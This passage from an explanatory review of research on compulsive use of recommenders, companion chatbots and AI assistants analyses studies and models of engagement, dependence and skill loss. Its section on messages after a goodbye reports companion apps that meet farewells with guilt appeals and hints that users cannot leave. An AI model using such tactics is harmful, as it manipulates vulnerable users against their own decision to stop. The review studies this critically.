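|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture on language models | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |
| Popular science programme | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat video | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Online gambling (off the platform) | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |
| Exam revision (off the platform) | 10 | 2 | 4 |

If the platform recommends the lecture to the gambler, he ignores it and gambles, which is worth 1 to him. The cat video keeps him from gambling but is worth only 2, so the best recommendation is the science programme, which is worth 6. The same programme would harm the student because it would replace revision, which is worth 10 to her. The lecture is a better recommendation for her because it isn't tempting enough to keep her from revising.

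The recommender can't observe enrichment or temptation, so it has to infer them. The key assumption is that people put more weight on enrichment when they rate something than when they choose it. Suppose the weight is 0.75 for ratings and 0.25 for choices. The science programme then has a rating score of 6.25 and a choice score of 6.75, and the recommender can work out its enrichment:

u = 1.5 × rating score − 0.5 × choice score = 9.375 − 3.375 = 6

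If the weights were the other way round, the same calculation would give the cat video's temptation value, 9, as its enrichment value. If the two weights were equal, ratings and choices would carry the same information, and the recommender could not separate the two values. Armstrong and Mindermann's result explains why some assumption about the weights is unavoidable. The assumption made here is plausible for someone who reviews a film the next day, but less so for someone who taps a star at midnight before the next episode starts.

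Anwar and colleagues prove that a recommender that knows everything except which outside option is available in a given round does best by choosing the item with the highest expected enrichment for that round. In a simulation of 1,000 users, their method gave users more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, enrichment alone or temptation alone, even when it had to estimate the hidden values. When the outside options were tempting and of little value, recommending by clicks did better than recommending by ratings because it kept users away from something worse.

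The researchers also used ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site. MovieLens has no record of which films people turned down, so the researchers simulated people's choices. They assumed that ratings reflected only enrichment, estimated temptation from the simulated choices, and tested their method in a simulation built from those estimates. The method did best there too, but no real person received a recommendation from it. The results show that the method works if its assumptions hold, but not whether they do hold. A company using the method would also have to find out how much its users value what they do elsewhere, probably by asking them.

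### Return visits and surveys

A platform could look at whether people come back, rather than ask them to rate items. Agarwal and colleagues propose a "System 2 recommender" (psychologists use "System 2" for slow, deliberate thinking). According to Milli and colleagues, it models when users return and treats this as evidence of whether the recommendations fit their considered preferences. The idea is that opening an app tends to be more deliberate than staying on it.

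Suppose that users in Kleinberg and colleagues' model differ only in W, the value of their time, and that the platform raises p from 0.5 to 0.7. With v at 1.5 and q at 0.8, users visited before the change if their time was worth less than 1.25 per item, but afterward only if it was worth less than about 1.02. Those who still visited watched an average of 7.3 items instead of 6. A company that looked only at session length would record an improvement, but one that also counted visitors would see that some had left.

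The signal depends on users correctly predicting what a visit will be like. If Daniel believes he will stop as soon as he has had enough, he expects a gain of 2.5 each evening. When p is 0.8, he loses 1.5 instead, but he returns the next evening because he again expects to gain 2.5. Return visits are therefore least reliable as a signal for naive users. Habit, notifications and the fear of missing out can also bring people back.

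Surveys avoid some of these problems. According to Anwar and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues propose combining engagement with surveys about individual items and a measure of how varied a person's engagement is. Measuring variety may help identify someone who is stuck on one kind of content, but a person can also spend a whole evening on a varied feed without meaning to.

Companies get far fewer survey answers than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using the answers to learn where engagement is a good guide to satisfaction. A platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming.

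It could also ask users how long they had wanted to stay. In the first row of the earlier table, users want five items and watch six, and the one unwanted item implies a p of 0.5. Four unwanted items would imply a p of 0.8. Zero unwanted use would be the wrong goal, because a platform could reach it by driving everyone away. And when moreish content is also better, as in the example where v rises with p, people are best off watching about 1.2 more items than they wanted.

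The accuracy of these estimates depends on the survey answers. A survey at midnight can't record how Daniel will feel at six in the morning, and people who answer surveys may differ from those who dismiss them.

### Users who try to train the feed

Users may also try to steer a recommender, for example by skipping things they don't want to see more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out how far ahead users have to look for this to be worthwhile. In his model, users decide deliberately whether to engage with an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The recommender is optimized to keep users engaged, and it uses their decisions to infer what kind of user each one is.

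One of his examples is a woman who wants calm music while she works. She also loves a certain singer, whose songs distract her but keep her listening for longer. Suppose calm music is worth 10 units per choice and the singer 8. If she accepts the singer's songs, the recommender goes on playing them. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time but calm music from then on. Over five choices both plans give her 40 units, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five choices ahead. In general, her horizon must be longer than

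r_b / (r_b − r_a)

where r_b is her reward from the item she prefers and r_a her reward from the tempting one. The closer the two rewards are, the more foresight she needs. If the singer were worth 9, she would have to look more than ten choices ahead. This threshold applies when the recommender's experience with other users pushes it strongly towards the tempting item. If enough people share her tastes, she can steer it without such foresight.

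A button that takes some effort to press can make this easier, because she can show her dislike without giving up everything she enjoys. Suppose the singer holds her attention twice as long as calm music does, and pressing the button takes 1 unit of effort. She can then accept the singer about half the time, which is worth 4 units, and press the button, which leaves her with 3 for that choice. She now benefits overall if she looks more than 3.5 choices ahead, rather than more than 5. The effort matters because people who are happy with the singer have no reason to make it.

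This remedy depends on users acting with foresight, which compulsive users are least able to do. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and discount the future at a steady rate, and that the recommender knows how each type of user behaves. But a person with present bias might plan every day to start skipping the singer tomorrow, and someone who keeps going on impulse may never consider the button.

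### When the recommender changes and the user does not

A temporary change can also raise or lower people's use after it ends because of what the recommender learned in the meantime. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found signs of this in an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, to reduce late-night use, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a random tenth of users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the person's feed.

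The researchers analysed 200,000 users, half of them from the campaign group. About 18 per cent of that group received a reminder, compared with 2 per cent of the others. During the campaign, the group's late-night use was 14.75 per cent higher than other users', and its total use was 2.18 per cent higher. Late-night use was still 3.6 per cent higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Total use stayed about 1 per cent higher for six weeks, then the difference faded.

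Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender new information. A recommender that underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos seldom shows that person any, so it has little chance to correct the estimate. The reminders made it show them anyway. Some people watched with interest, and the recommender changed what it showed them after the campaign.

Someone who saw only usage data could easily mistake a recommender's adaptation for a user's habit. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, some of the reduction in use that lasted after the bonus ended may have come from recommenders that had learned from the lighter use and become worse at holding people's attention, rather than from a change in people's tastes. The difference matters because the company could reverse a change in the recommender overnight, whereas a habit takes time to fade. It also affects Allcott and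 colleagues' estimate of 48 minutes a day, half of which depends on habit.

The Chinese experiment provides some evidence that habit is not the whole explanation. The campaign group's feeds changed across many of the 38 categories, showing more games, anime and sport and fewer books, cars and news as a share of the feed. The biggest gains were in categories that people who liked celebrity videos had also tended to see. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would instead have led people to repeat what they already watched. The campaign's ranking change did not apply to live broadcasts, and people watched those as much as before, so they had apparently not become more attached to the app in general.

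Other results fit the explanation less well. After the campaign, the share of celebrity videos in people's feeds rose by only 0.58 per cent of its usual level, compared with 3.89 per cent for games. We would expect a larger rise if the recommender had mainly discovered a hidden taste for celebrities. The researchers also expected the largest changes among people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Another possibility is that people got used to staying up later and watched different things at that hour, and the recommender then adapted to the new habit.

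The size of the effect is also uncertain. If the reminders worked only on people who received one because of the campaign, those people's late-night use must have risen by about 93 per cent, a large increase for one short clip. Luo and colleagues treated each person's days as independent, which overstates the precision of their estimates, but the increase during the campaign is still too large to be chance. They may have underestimated it, because the recommender also learns from all its users together and may have changed the comparison group's feeds. They did not measure welfare, so the extra viewing could reflect better videos, lost sleep or both.

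A platform could separate changes in users' habits from the recommender's adaptation by freezing the recommender for some users. It could pay a random group to cut down for three weeks. For half of that group, and half of an unpaid comparison group, it would keep choosing videos with the model from before the payments began. Any reduction that lasts under the frozen model can't be due to the recommender learning from the lighter use. If paid users later watched 12 minutes a day less than unpaid users under the normal recommender, but only 8 minutes less under the frozen one, adaptation would account for about 4 of the 12 minutes. Outside researchers could pay people to cut down, but they would need the company's help to freeze the recommender.

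## Companion chatbots and emotional conversations

A recommender influences people mainly through what it picks for them, but a chatbot can also influence them through its manner. For example, the company behind Helen's companion can make it warmer or cooler towards her. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and four per cent did so every day. Most used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, so this kind of use is not confined to companion apps.

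The survey began a randomised trial to test whether people can come to want a chatbot more while liking it less, as Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction would predict.

### A model with adjustable warmth

Kirk and colleagues used Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that anyone can download and modify. The model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers trained a "steering vector", another list of numbers that they could add to these, on thousands of pairs of responses, one that tried to build a relationship and one that avoided it. A multiplier set the vector's strength. At +1, the model joked, talked about feelings and experiences as if it had them, and took a personal interest in the user. At 0 it behaved as usual, and at −1 it was cold and formal.

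Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through a conversation, instructed models dropped about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while strongly steered models moved less than a quarter of a point.

In the main trial, 1,996 people talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five strengths, to emotional topics or debates about British policy, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In a second trial, another 1,506 people had one session and answered questions again about a month later.

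After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People seem to have tired of warmth, which explains about half of the change. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points a session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19 a session, or nearly 4 points. Anyone who compared the two after one session would have overestimated the lasting difference almost threefold. People found both kinds equally helpful throughout.

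Engagement and attachment both peaked at a warmth strength of about +0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. They estimate that the median 2025 model corresponds to a strength of 0.28.

Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", a feeling Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It was 6 points higher on average with relationship-seeking versions of the AI, and it rose by about 2 points a week across all conditions, somewhat faster with warmer models. Over the same weeks, participants felt less and less understood by the AI. At the end of the month, those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions were also 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship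 in future, after adjusting for their inclination at the start. A single session had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later.

When the trial ended, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Forty-four per cent did. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in the single-session trial, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Overall, the rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions.

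### Four profiles of liking and wanting

Averages can't show whether wanting rose and liking fell in the same person, so Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend in each for every participant. They used the daily ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was as their measure of liking, and the weekly answers about sadness as their measure of wanting. They then grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

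| | Liking rose | Liking fell |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting rose | 45.2% | 23.0% |
| Wanting fell | 13.8% | 18.1% |

Kirk and colleagues see signs of dependency forming in the 23 per cent whose wanting rose while their liking fell. But the classification uses only the direction of each trend. Someone whose liking fell from 80 to 79 while her sadness rose from 20 to 21 would belong to this group. Each person gave only four weekly answers, so the estimates of wanting also depend heavily on the average trend, which was upward.

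Some people would also be in this group by chance. Wanting rose for 68.2 per cent of participants, and liking fell for 41.1 per cent. If the two changes were independent, about 28 per cent of people (0.682 × 0.411) would have shown both. The actual share was lower, at 23 per cent, because wanting and liking tended to rise or fall together, so this share is not in itself evidence of an unusual process.

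The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine of how many people must receive a treatment for one more of them to have a bad outcome:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected with the treatment − share affected without it)

For every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking model rather than a relationship-avoiding one, one more person fitted the dependency profile, a difference of about 4 percentage points. Together with the odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25 per cent of people with a relationship-seeking model fitted the profile, compared with 21 per cent of those with a relationship-avoiding one. The difference was the same for emotional topics compared with political ones. Among people who had both a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics, there was one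 more case for every 11 people than among those who had neither, or roughly 27 per cent compared with 18 per cent.

Both groups used AI, and most people who fitted the profile would have fitted it anyway, so these figures do not mean that one companion user in 11 becomes dependent. The evidence for an effect of warmth alone is fairly weak (p = 0.025 in a one-sided test for an increase). It is stronger for the combination (p = 0.002), which is closest to what Helen does every evening.

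### What sadness at parting can measure

Researchers usually measure wanting by what an animal or person does to get something. Sadness when something ends is different from wanting. A family can be sad on the last day of a good holiday and still go home without difficulty. Ruth would probably be sad if her assistant closed down.

Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the model permanently, so some of the apparent growth in desire may be an ordinary reaction to losing access. Participants also could not act on a desire for more use, because the researchers set the number of sessions and paid people to attend.

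The weekly questionnaire came closer to measuring wanting when it asked whether people wished they could talk to the AI about problems or decisions between sessions. Kirk and colleagues combined the answers with those to a question about whether people had used the AI's information or advice. Relationship-seeking versions of the AI raised this combined measure by 2.7 points, less than half of their effect on sadness. A future trial could make the model available on some evenings and count how often people return, or ask them to put a price on an extra session.

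A stronger intention to seek AI companionship doesn't depend on the sadness question, but it also has more than one explanation. Some people may have enjoyed talking to a chatbot and sensibly decided to do it more. The trial is good evidence that a chatbot's manner can increase attachment without making the chatbot more helpful, but not that people used it compulsively, because participants didn't choose how long to talk and so couldn't talk longer than they had planned.

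The researchers also measured depression, anxiety, loneliness, general well-being and social contact before and after the month. Relationship-seeking versions made no difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05) and no clear difference to social health (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). A month of short conversations with a warm model therefore had at most a small benefit over a month with a cold one.

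People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. They did no worse than people who had only a single session, while the policy group did slightly better. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have replaced something more useful rather than directly causing harm. This interpretation depends on comparing two groups of volunteers who signed up for different trials.

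### Minutes that people chose

In an earlier trial at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 2025). They randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice, or a more expressive and emotionally engaging voice) and one type of topic (personal, impersonal, or the person's own choice).

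In the first analysis, from March 2025, people who used either voice were less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who used text for the same number of minutes. But the assigned version also affected how long people talked, from an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text to 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who talked for five minutes a day was therefore above average in the text group but below average in the engaging-voice group, so random assignment no longer makes such users comparable across the groups.

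The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures, whichever version they were assigned.

People may have talked to the chatbot more because they were having a lonely month, so the link between long conversations and loneliness doesn't show that the conversations made them lonelier. The researchers allowed for how lonely people were at the start, but that doesn't account for later events, such as a break-up in the second week. Cathy Mengying Fang, one of the researchers, warned against concluding that more use necessarily has bad consequences, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness*.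 The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain why participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks.

People randomly assigned to the engaging voice talked for 1.8 minutes a day longer than people assigned to text, and OpenAI reports that the engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text. So a company can make a chatbot more engaging without measurable harm, at least on this scale. But that difference is small, and even the heaviest user in the trial averaged only 28 minutes a day. Nearly three-quarters of participants had never used a companion chatbot.

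OpenAI also found that a small group of ChatGPT users accounts for most emotional use, so averages across all users might not show an effect on that group. The study described earlier randomly assigned people to take a two-week break from AI, but most of those who took the break used ChatGPT as a tool. No trial has yet randomly changed how much people talk to a companion chatbot when, like Helen, they spend whole evenings with it.

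### Messages after a goodbye

Usage logs seldom record what a person meant to do, but a goodbye shows that the user intends to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined 1,200 real farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps. In 43 per cent of them, the app responded with one of six emotional tactics. These included appeals to guilt, hints that the user would miss something, and language implying that the chatbot could stop the user from leaving. A later version of the paper gives the share as over one-third. Five of the six companies' apps used such tactics, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025).

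The researchers then tested the tactics in randomised experiments. People who received a manipulative reply after saying goodbye kept engaging for longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* attributes this to curiosity and anger, not enjoyment. Some participants said they felt guilty or "creeped out". The tactics worked on ordinary adults after only a brief conversation, so they do not require a long attachment. In the Harvard Gazette interview, De Freitas warned that companies using these tactics risk customer loss, bad word of mouth and even legal liability.

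This is unusually direct evidence that a design feature can raise engagement without pleasing the user, and it comes from people who had just decided to leave. But it doesn't quite measure compulsive use. Curiosity would be a good reason to stay if the chatbot had something worth hearing, and someone who replies angrily may be fully in control. The extra time may also be short.

Counting messages after a goodbye would miss other kinds of overuse. Daniel had planned to stop at ten past ten but doesn't say goodbye until midnight. If it then let him go politely, the count would show no problem with the chatbot.

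### What addiction questionnaires ask

Researchers who want to find compulsive users often turn to questionnaires, most of which borrow from clinical definitions of other addictions. The American Psychiatric Association's manual lists nine criteria for internet gaming disorder, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*:

- preoccupation with gaming
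- withdrawal symptoms
- tolerance, or needing more to get the same effect
- loss of control
- loss of other interests
- continuing despite known problems
- deceiving others about the time spent
- playing to escape
- losing a job, relationship or similar opportunity

A person has to meet at least five criteria within 12 months. The World Health Organization's classification lists three core features: having impaired control over gaming, giving it growing priority over other activities, and continuing despite negative consequences.

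Only some of these criteria distinguish Ruth from Daniel. Suppose Ruth thinks about Rome during the day, misses the conversations when she is on holiday, has gone from one hour a night to two, has given up crosswords and sometimes uses the assistant to forget a bad day. She meets five criteria, although she has always kept to her plans. Daniel can no longer control how he spends his evenings and carries on although he knows he is losing sleep. If he has none of the other symptoms, he meets only two criteria.

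A clinician would also ask whether use causes distress or impairs daily life, and would presumably not diagnose Ruth with a disorder. A questionnaire score that just adds up the answers does not include that judgement. Even a consistent planner's habit can involve withdrawal, tolerance and lost interests. Of the nine criteria, loss of control comes closest to compulsive use.

Several studies use the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which adapts this clinical tradition. Its 11 items cover matters such as preoccupation, difficulty controlling use, interference with tasks and sleep, hiding one's use, and turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. When its developers tested it, people with higher scores also reported more depression and distress. That suggests the scale measures more than heavy use, but it doesn't show whether heavy use caused the distress.

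### Accounts from Reddit

Shen and colleagues analysed 334 posts and comments from 14 Reddit forums in which users described addictive use of chatbots. They identified three types of such use, which they call escapist roleplay, pseudosocial companionship and epistemic rabbit holes. Helen probably comes closest to the second type, and Daniel, with his questions about Rome, to the third.

Shen and colleagues trace all three to what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon: users can get exactly what they want with very little effort. They also found that what users said helped them recover varied by type. For example, finding a substitute activity may work better for people hooked on roleplay. If this holds up, a single remedy for "chatbot addiction" would help some people much more than others.

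The accounts describe conflict with other parts of life and failed attempts to stop, much as in other behavioural addictions. This similarity is partly a result of how the researchers selected the posts. They found the forums by searching for terms such as "addiction", "hooked" and "obsession", and counted a search result as relevant if it described chatbot use in ways that fitted an existing definition of behavioural addiction. The posts are good evidence that some people feel unable to stop, but they can't show how many feel this way, or whether the same symptoms are common among contented users.

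### People who call themselves dependent

Even people who say they depend on chatbots often disagree with the statements on dependence scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. The 74 who agreed that they were dependent on chatbots gave a median answer of 2 on a four-point scale to "I rely too much on AI chatbots", which indicates disagreement. Their median was also 2 for feeling uneasy, anxious or upset without access, and 1 out of 5, the strongest disagreement, for being unable to bear losing access.

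People who called themselves dependent on chatbots typically used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others. The two groups did not clearly differ in how long each session lasted. Milton and colleagues point out that some US states require companion chatbots to show a warning after three hours of use, which would miss people who use a chatbot often but briefly. They do not think their results are enough to justify changing those laws.

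Participants in a study by Milton and colleagues described dependence as habitual use, saving effort, handing over their thinking and fearing the loss of skills. Only five of the 74 participants used chatbots for companionship. The team concludes that researchers should rebuild their measures around users' own experience.

Another possible explanation is that the scales measured something different from what the users meant by "dependent." A commuter may say she depends on her car without feeling anxious when it is parked. If young adults use the word in this sense, their low scores on a scale built to detect something like addiction are accurate. It would be a mistake to count the 74 as addicted, or to conclude from their low scores that they have no problem. Some of them regretted how much they had handed over, and a scale that measures distress when access is unavailable was unlikely to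 detect that regret.

### Motives a year earlier

Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026), in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, looked for warning signs that precede problematic use. They followed up with participants in a five-week experiment from 2024, in which some people used AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day and others carried on as usual. A year later, 114 of the original 149 participants completed a version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale. The two groups did not differ detectably, so there was no sign that five weeks of assigned emotional use had caused lasting problems.

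Problematic use was rare. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint. People who had been more motivated to use AI a year earlier, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, tended to score higher. The study was too small to rank the four motives.

Suh and colleagues also asked what people currently used AI for. Using it to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for more of the link between motives and problematic use than frequency of use did. They suggest developers watch for a drift towards emotional use, even among people who start with practical aims. But they measured the purpose of use only at the end, at the same time as problematic use, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's use had drifted.

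The questions also overlap, because the original scale counts turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a symptom. Someone who uses AI to manage her feelings will therefore score higher almost by definition. Suh and colleagues also dropped the statement about trying and failing to cut down, because another questionnaire in the same survey covered a similar topic, and added one about becoming fully absorbed. These changes make their score less useful for distinguishing Daniel from Ruth, who is fully absorbed every night and happy about it.

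### The dispute over the word "addiction"

In 2025, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández, Cora von Hammerstein and Joël Billieux argued in the journal *Addictive Behaviors* that people are not becoming "AIholics". In Suh and colleagues' summary, they argued that researchers should not treat intensive ChatGPT use as a disorder without clear evidence of impaired control, distress, negative consequences and trouble functioning. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues thought existing studies lacked this evidence.

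The follow-up gives them some support, since so few people scored even above the midpoint. The young adults who called themselves dependent but rejected most of the symptoms also give them some support. A questionnaire about being absorbed, wanting access and feeling better afterwards could make almost any activity people enjoy look like a disorder. The label can also do harm if it makes someone like Ruth ashamed of her evenings or leads a company to restrict them.

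Shen and colleagues agree that researchers should avoid treating everyday behaviour as an illness, but reply that leaving real problems undiagnosed also harms people. They present the Reddit accounts as evidence that such problems exist. Surveys of a few hundred ordinary adults would contain very few severe cases, so low average scores are weak evidence about people at the extreme. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their sample can't support claims about people whose use becomes severe. The sample also probably understated the problem, because the people who dropped out had been more impulsive and more likely to report a mental health condition.

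Both sides could be right about different people. The critics are more convincing when they object to estimating the number of addicts from questionnaire scores. Their opponents are right that the lack of an agreed diagnosis is no reason for clinicians to turn away someone who is losing sleep, work or friends. Neither position does much to settle whether most users' use is compulsive, since use can be compulsive without being a disorder.

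### Relief and lasting benefit

Talking to an AI companion temporarily reduced loneliness in experiments by De Freitas and others, cited by Suh and colleagues, particularly when people felt heard by it. Suh and colleagues also cite work in which chatbots reduced anxiety and improved well-being as part of structured mental health programmes, with larger benefits for lonelier people and those with less support. A review of chatbots designed for clinical use found reductions in depression and distress, though the long-term effects remain uncertain. The results from structured programmes and clinical chatbots do not carry over directly to Helen, whose chatbot keeps her company every evening rather than guiding her through a course of treatment.

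Studies of companionship over longer periods are less encouraging. Suh and colleagues describe one in which people turned to companions because they were lonely, but continued use could leave them more cut off from others. Another found lower well-being among people who used chatbots for companionship, especially if they used them intensively or disclosed a great deal. Neither pattern shows that the chatbot was the cause, because people chose how much to use it, as they did in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

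In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood was 2.5 points out of 100 better after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, though this benefit shrank over the month. The mood benefit still counts even though psychosocial health did not improve, just as a paracetamol tablet can be worth taking for a headache even if the person's general health is the same a month later. If Helen's evenings are more pleasant with the chatbot and her days are no worse, she is better off by the standard of experienced happiness.

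The trial can't tell her whether that is so, because it recorded mood only just before and just after each conversation.

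## Assistants used for work and study

A student or programmer who opens an assistant usually wants to finish a task rather than find company. They may be tempted to skip the effort, and later find that they never learned to do the work themselves. Time spent is a poor guide to this kind of overuse, because copying an answer may take a minute, while asking for explanations may take an hour.

### The easy option and the skill it replaces

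Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, apply their earlier theory of costly self-control to a junior researcher who can hand her work to an AI. In each period she chooses between a short-term project, which pays 1 immediately if it succeeds, and a long-term project, which pays more but only in the next period. If she works alone, she can become skilled by the next period, and a skilled researcher always succeeds. If she uses AI, she stays unskilled. Her payoff in each period is

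r − α(τ − r)² + δr'

where r and r' are the direct payoffs that her choice brings in this period and the next, and δ is the weight she puts on the next period. The best direct payoff on offer now is τ, and α measures how hard she finds it to pass that up.

Suppose an unskilled researcher succeeds with probability 0.4 alone and 0.8 with AI. Let α be 0.8, and let G, the discounted value of a long-term success, be 1.5. Without AI, her highest expected immediate reward is 0.4. The long-term project gives no immediate reward, so its value to her is 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.472, and she prefers it to the short-term one. With AI available, she could expect an immediate reward of 0.8, which lowers the value of doing the long-term project unaided to 0.4 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.088.

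| Option | AI unavailable | AI available |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term project, alone | 0.4 | 0.272 |
| Long-term project, alone | 0.472 | 0.088 |
| Short-term project, with AI | – | 0.8 |
| Long-term project, with AI | – | 0.688 |

If she still works alone, she now prefers the short-term project. AI has changed her choice of project even though she doesn't use it, which Fudenberg and Levine call *reversal*. The result depends on squaring the gap between τ and r, which makes AI subtract 0.384 from the long-term project and only 0.128 from the short-term one. If the cost of resisting were proportional to the gap, AI would subtract the same amount from both, and their order would not change.

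Whether she leaves AI unused depends on her patience, δ. The short-term project with AI brings her 0.8 in every period. Working alone brings 0.272 now but 1 in every later period, once she is skilled. With G still at 1.5, she works alone only when δ is above about 0.725. Below that, there is *discouragement*, meaning that she lets AI do the short-term project although she would have taken on the long-term one if AI had not existed.

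When δ is between about 0.62 and 0.725, the researcher uses AI but would be better off if it did not exist. At 0.7, for example, becoming skilled gains her 0.2 in each later period, which is worth about 0.47 to her today. Without AI in the world, her first period of unaided work would bring 0.472, which is 0.328 less than she gets by using AI, so learning would be worth the sacrifice. With AI available, that first period brings only 0.272 and the sacrifice rises to 0.528, more than the skill is worth to her. A less patient researcher, with δ below this range, gains from AI even though she never acquires the skill.

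In *blowing off*, the researcher keeps the long-term project but has AI do it. This requires a weaker temptation. If α is 0.3, the long-term project with AI is worth 1.008, and she hands it to AI whenever δ is below about 0.76. But if α were zero, she would still hand it over whenever δ was below about 0.67. She would then have no self-control problem, and AI could not make her worse off, because ignoring it would take no self-control. A record of delegated projects would look the same in both cases.

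AI can also lead her to acquire a skill she would otherwise have avoided, an effect Fudenberg and Levine call *encouragement*. Suppose G is 4 and α is 3.6. Without AI, long-term work is worth 1.024 to her while she is unskilled. If she were skilled, she would get only 1, because certain success on a short-term project would tempt her away from long-term work. She therefore stays unskilled. With AI, she faces temptation even while she is unskilled, and her best option is then worth 0.896. If δ is above about 0.91, she now prefers to become skilled, though she ends up worse off than before AI arrived. Few people seem likely to stay unskilled to avoid temptation, so this effect seems less important in practice than the others.

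The researcher in this model either delegates a whole task or does it alone. Real users can also ask for a hint or an explanation, and experiments suggest that this matters.

### Working alone after using AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. Participants practised on a series of problems, and some of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the solution. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

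| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: AI group, control | Difference in standard deviations | Skipped: AI group, control | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57%, 74% | −0.45 | 20%, 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71%, 77% | −0.20 | 10%, 7% | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76%, 89% | −0.42 | 8%, 1% | 0.42 |

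The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The researchers kept 97 per cent of the AI group and only 74 per cent of the control group. In the second experiment they tested people's ability before offering help, and the gap in solved problems was 6 percentage points, down from 17 in the first. The second experiment is the largest and most convincing of the three, but its result for skipped problems could easily be due to chance.

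In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 per cent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, close to the 77 per cent solved by the control group, which had worked without AI. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people who chose to use AI in different ways may have differed from the start. Those who had AI but didn't use it solved 89 per cent, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, even though the pretest showed no clear difference. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of the research, since trials randomise access to AI but not how people use it.

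Skipping is also a weak measure of persistence here. Participants received the same pay whatever they did, and the researchers told them so. Someone who has just been getting answers in seconds might reasonably see no point in working out a fraction by hand for no extra pay.

Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, which makes them more likely to use AI next time. If so, AI use is habit-forming in Becker and Murphy's sense, but a consistent planner can form such a habit too. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes and tested people immediately afterwards, so they can't show how long the effect lasts. Liu and colleagues cite a longer trial, *ChatGPT as Cognitive Crutch*, as evidence of a lasting loss. In that trial, students took a surprise test 45 days after they had studied with or without ChatGPT.

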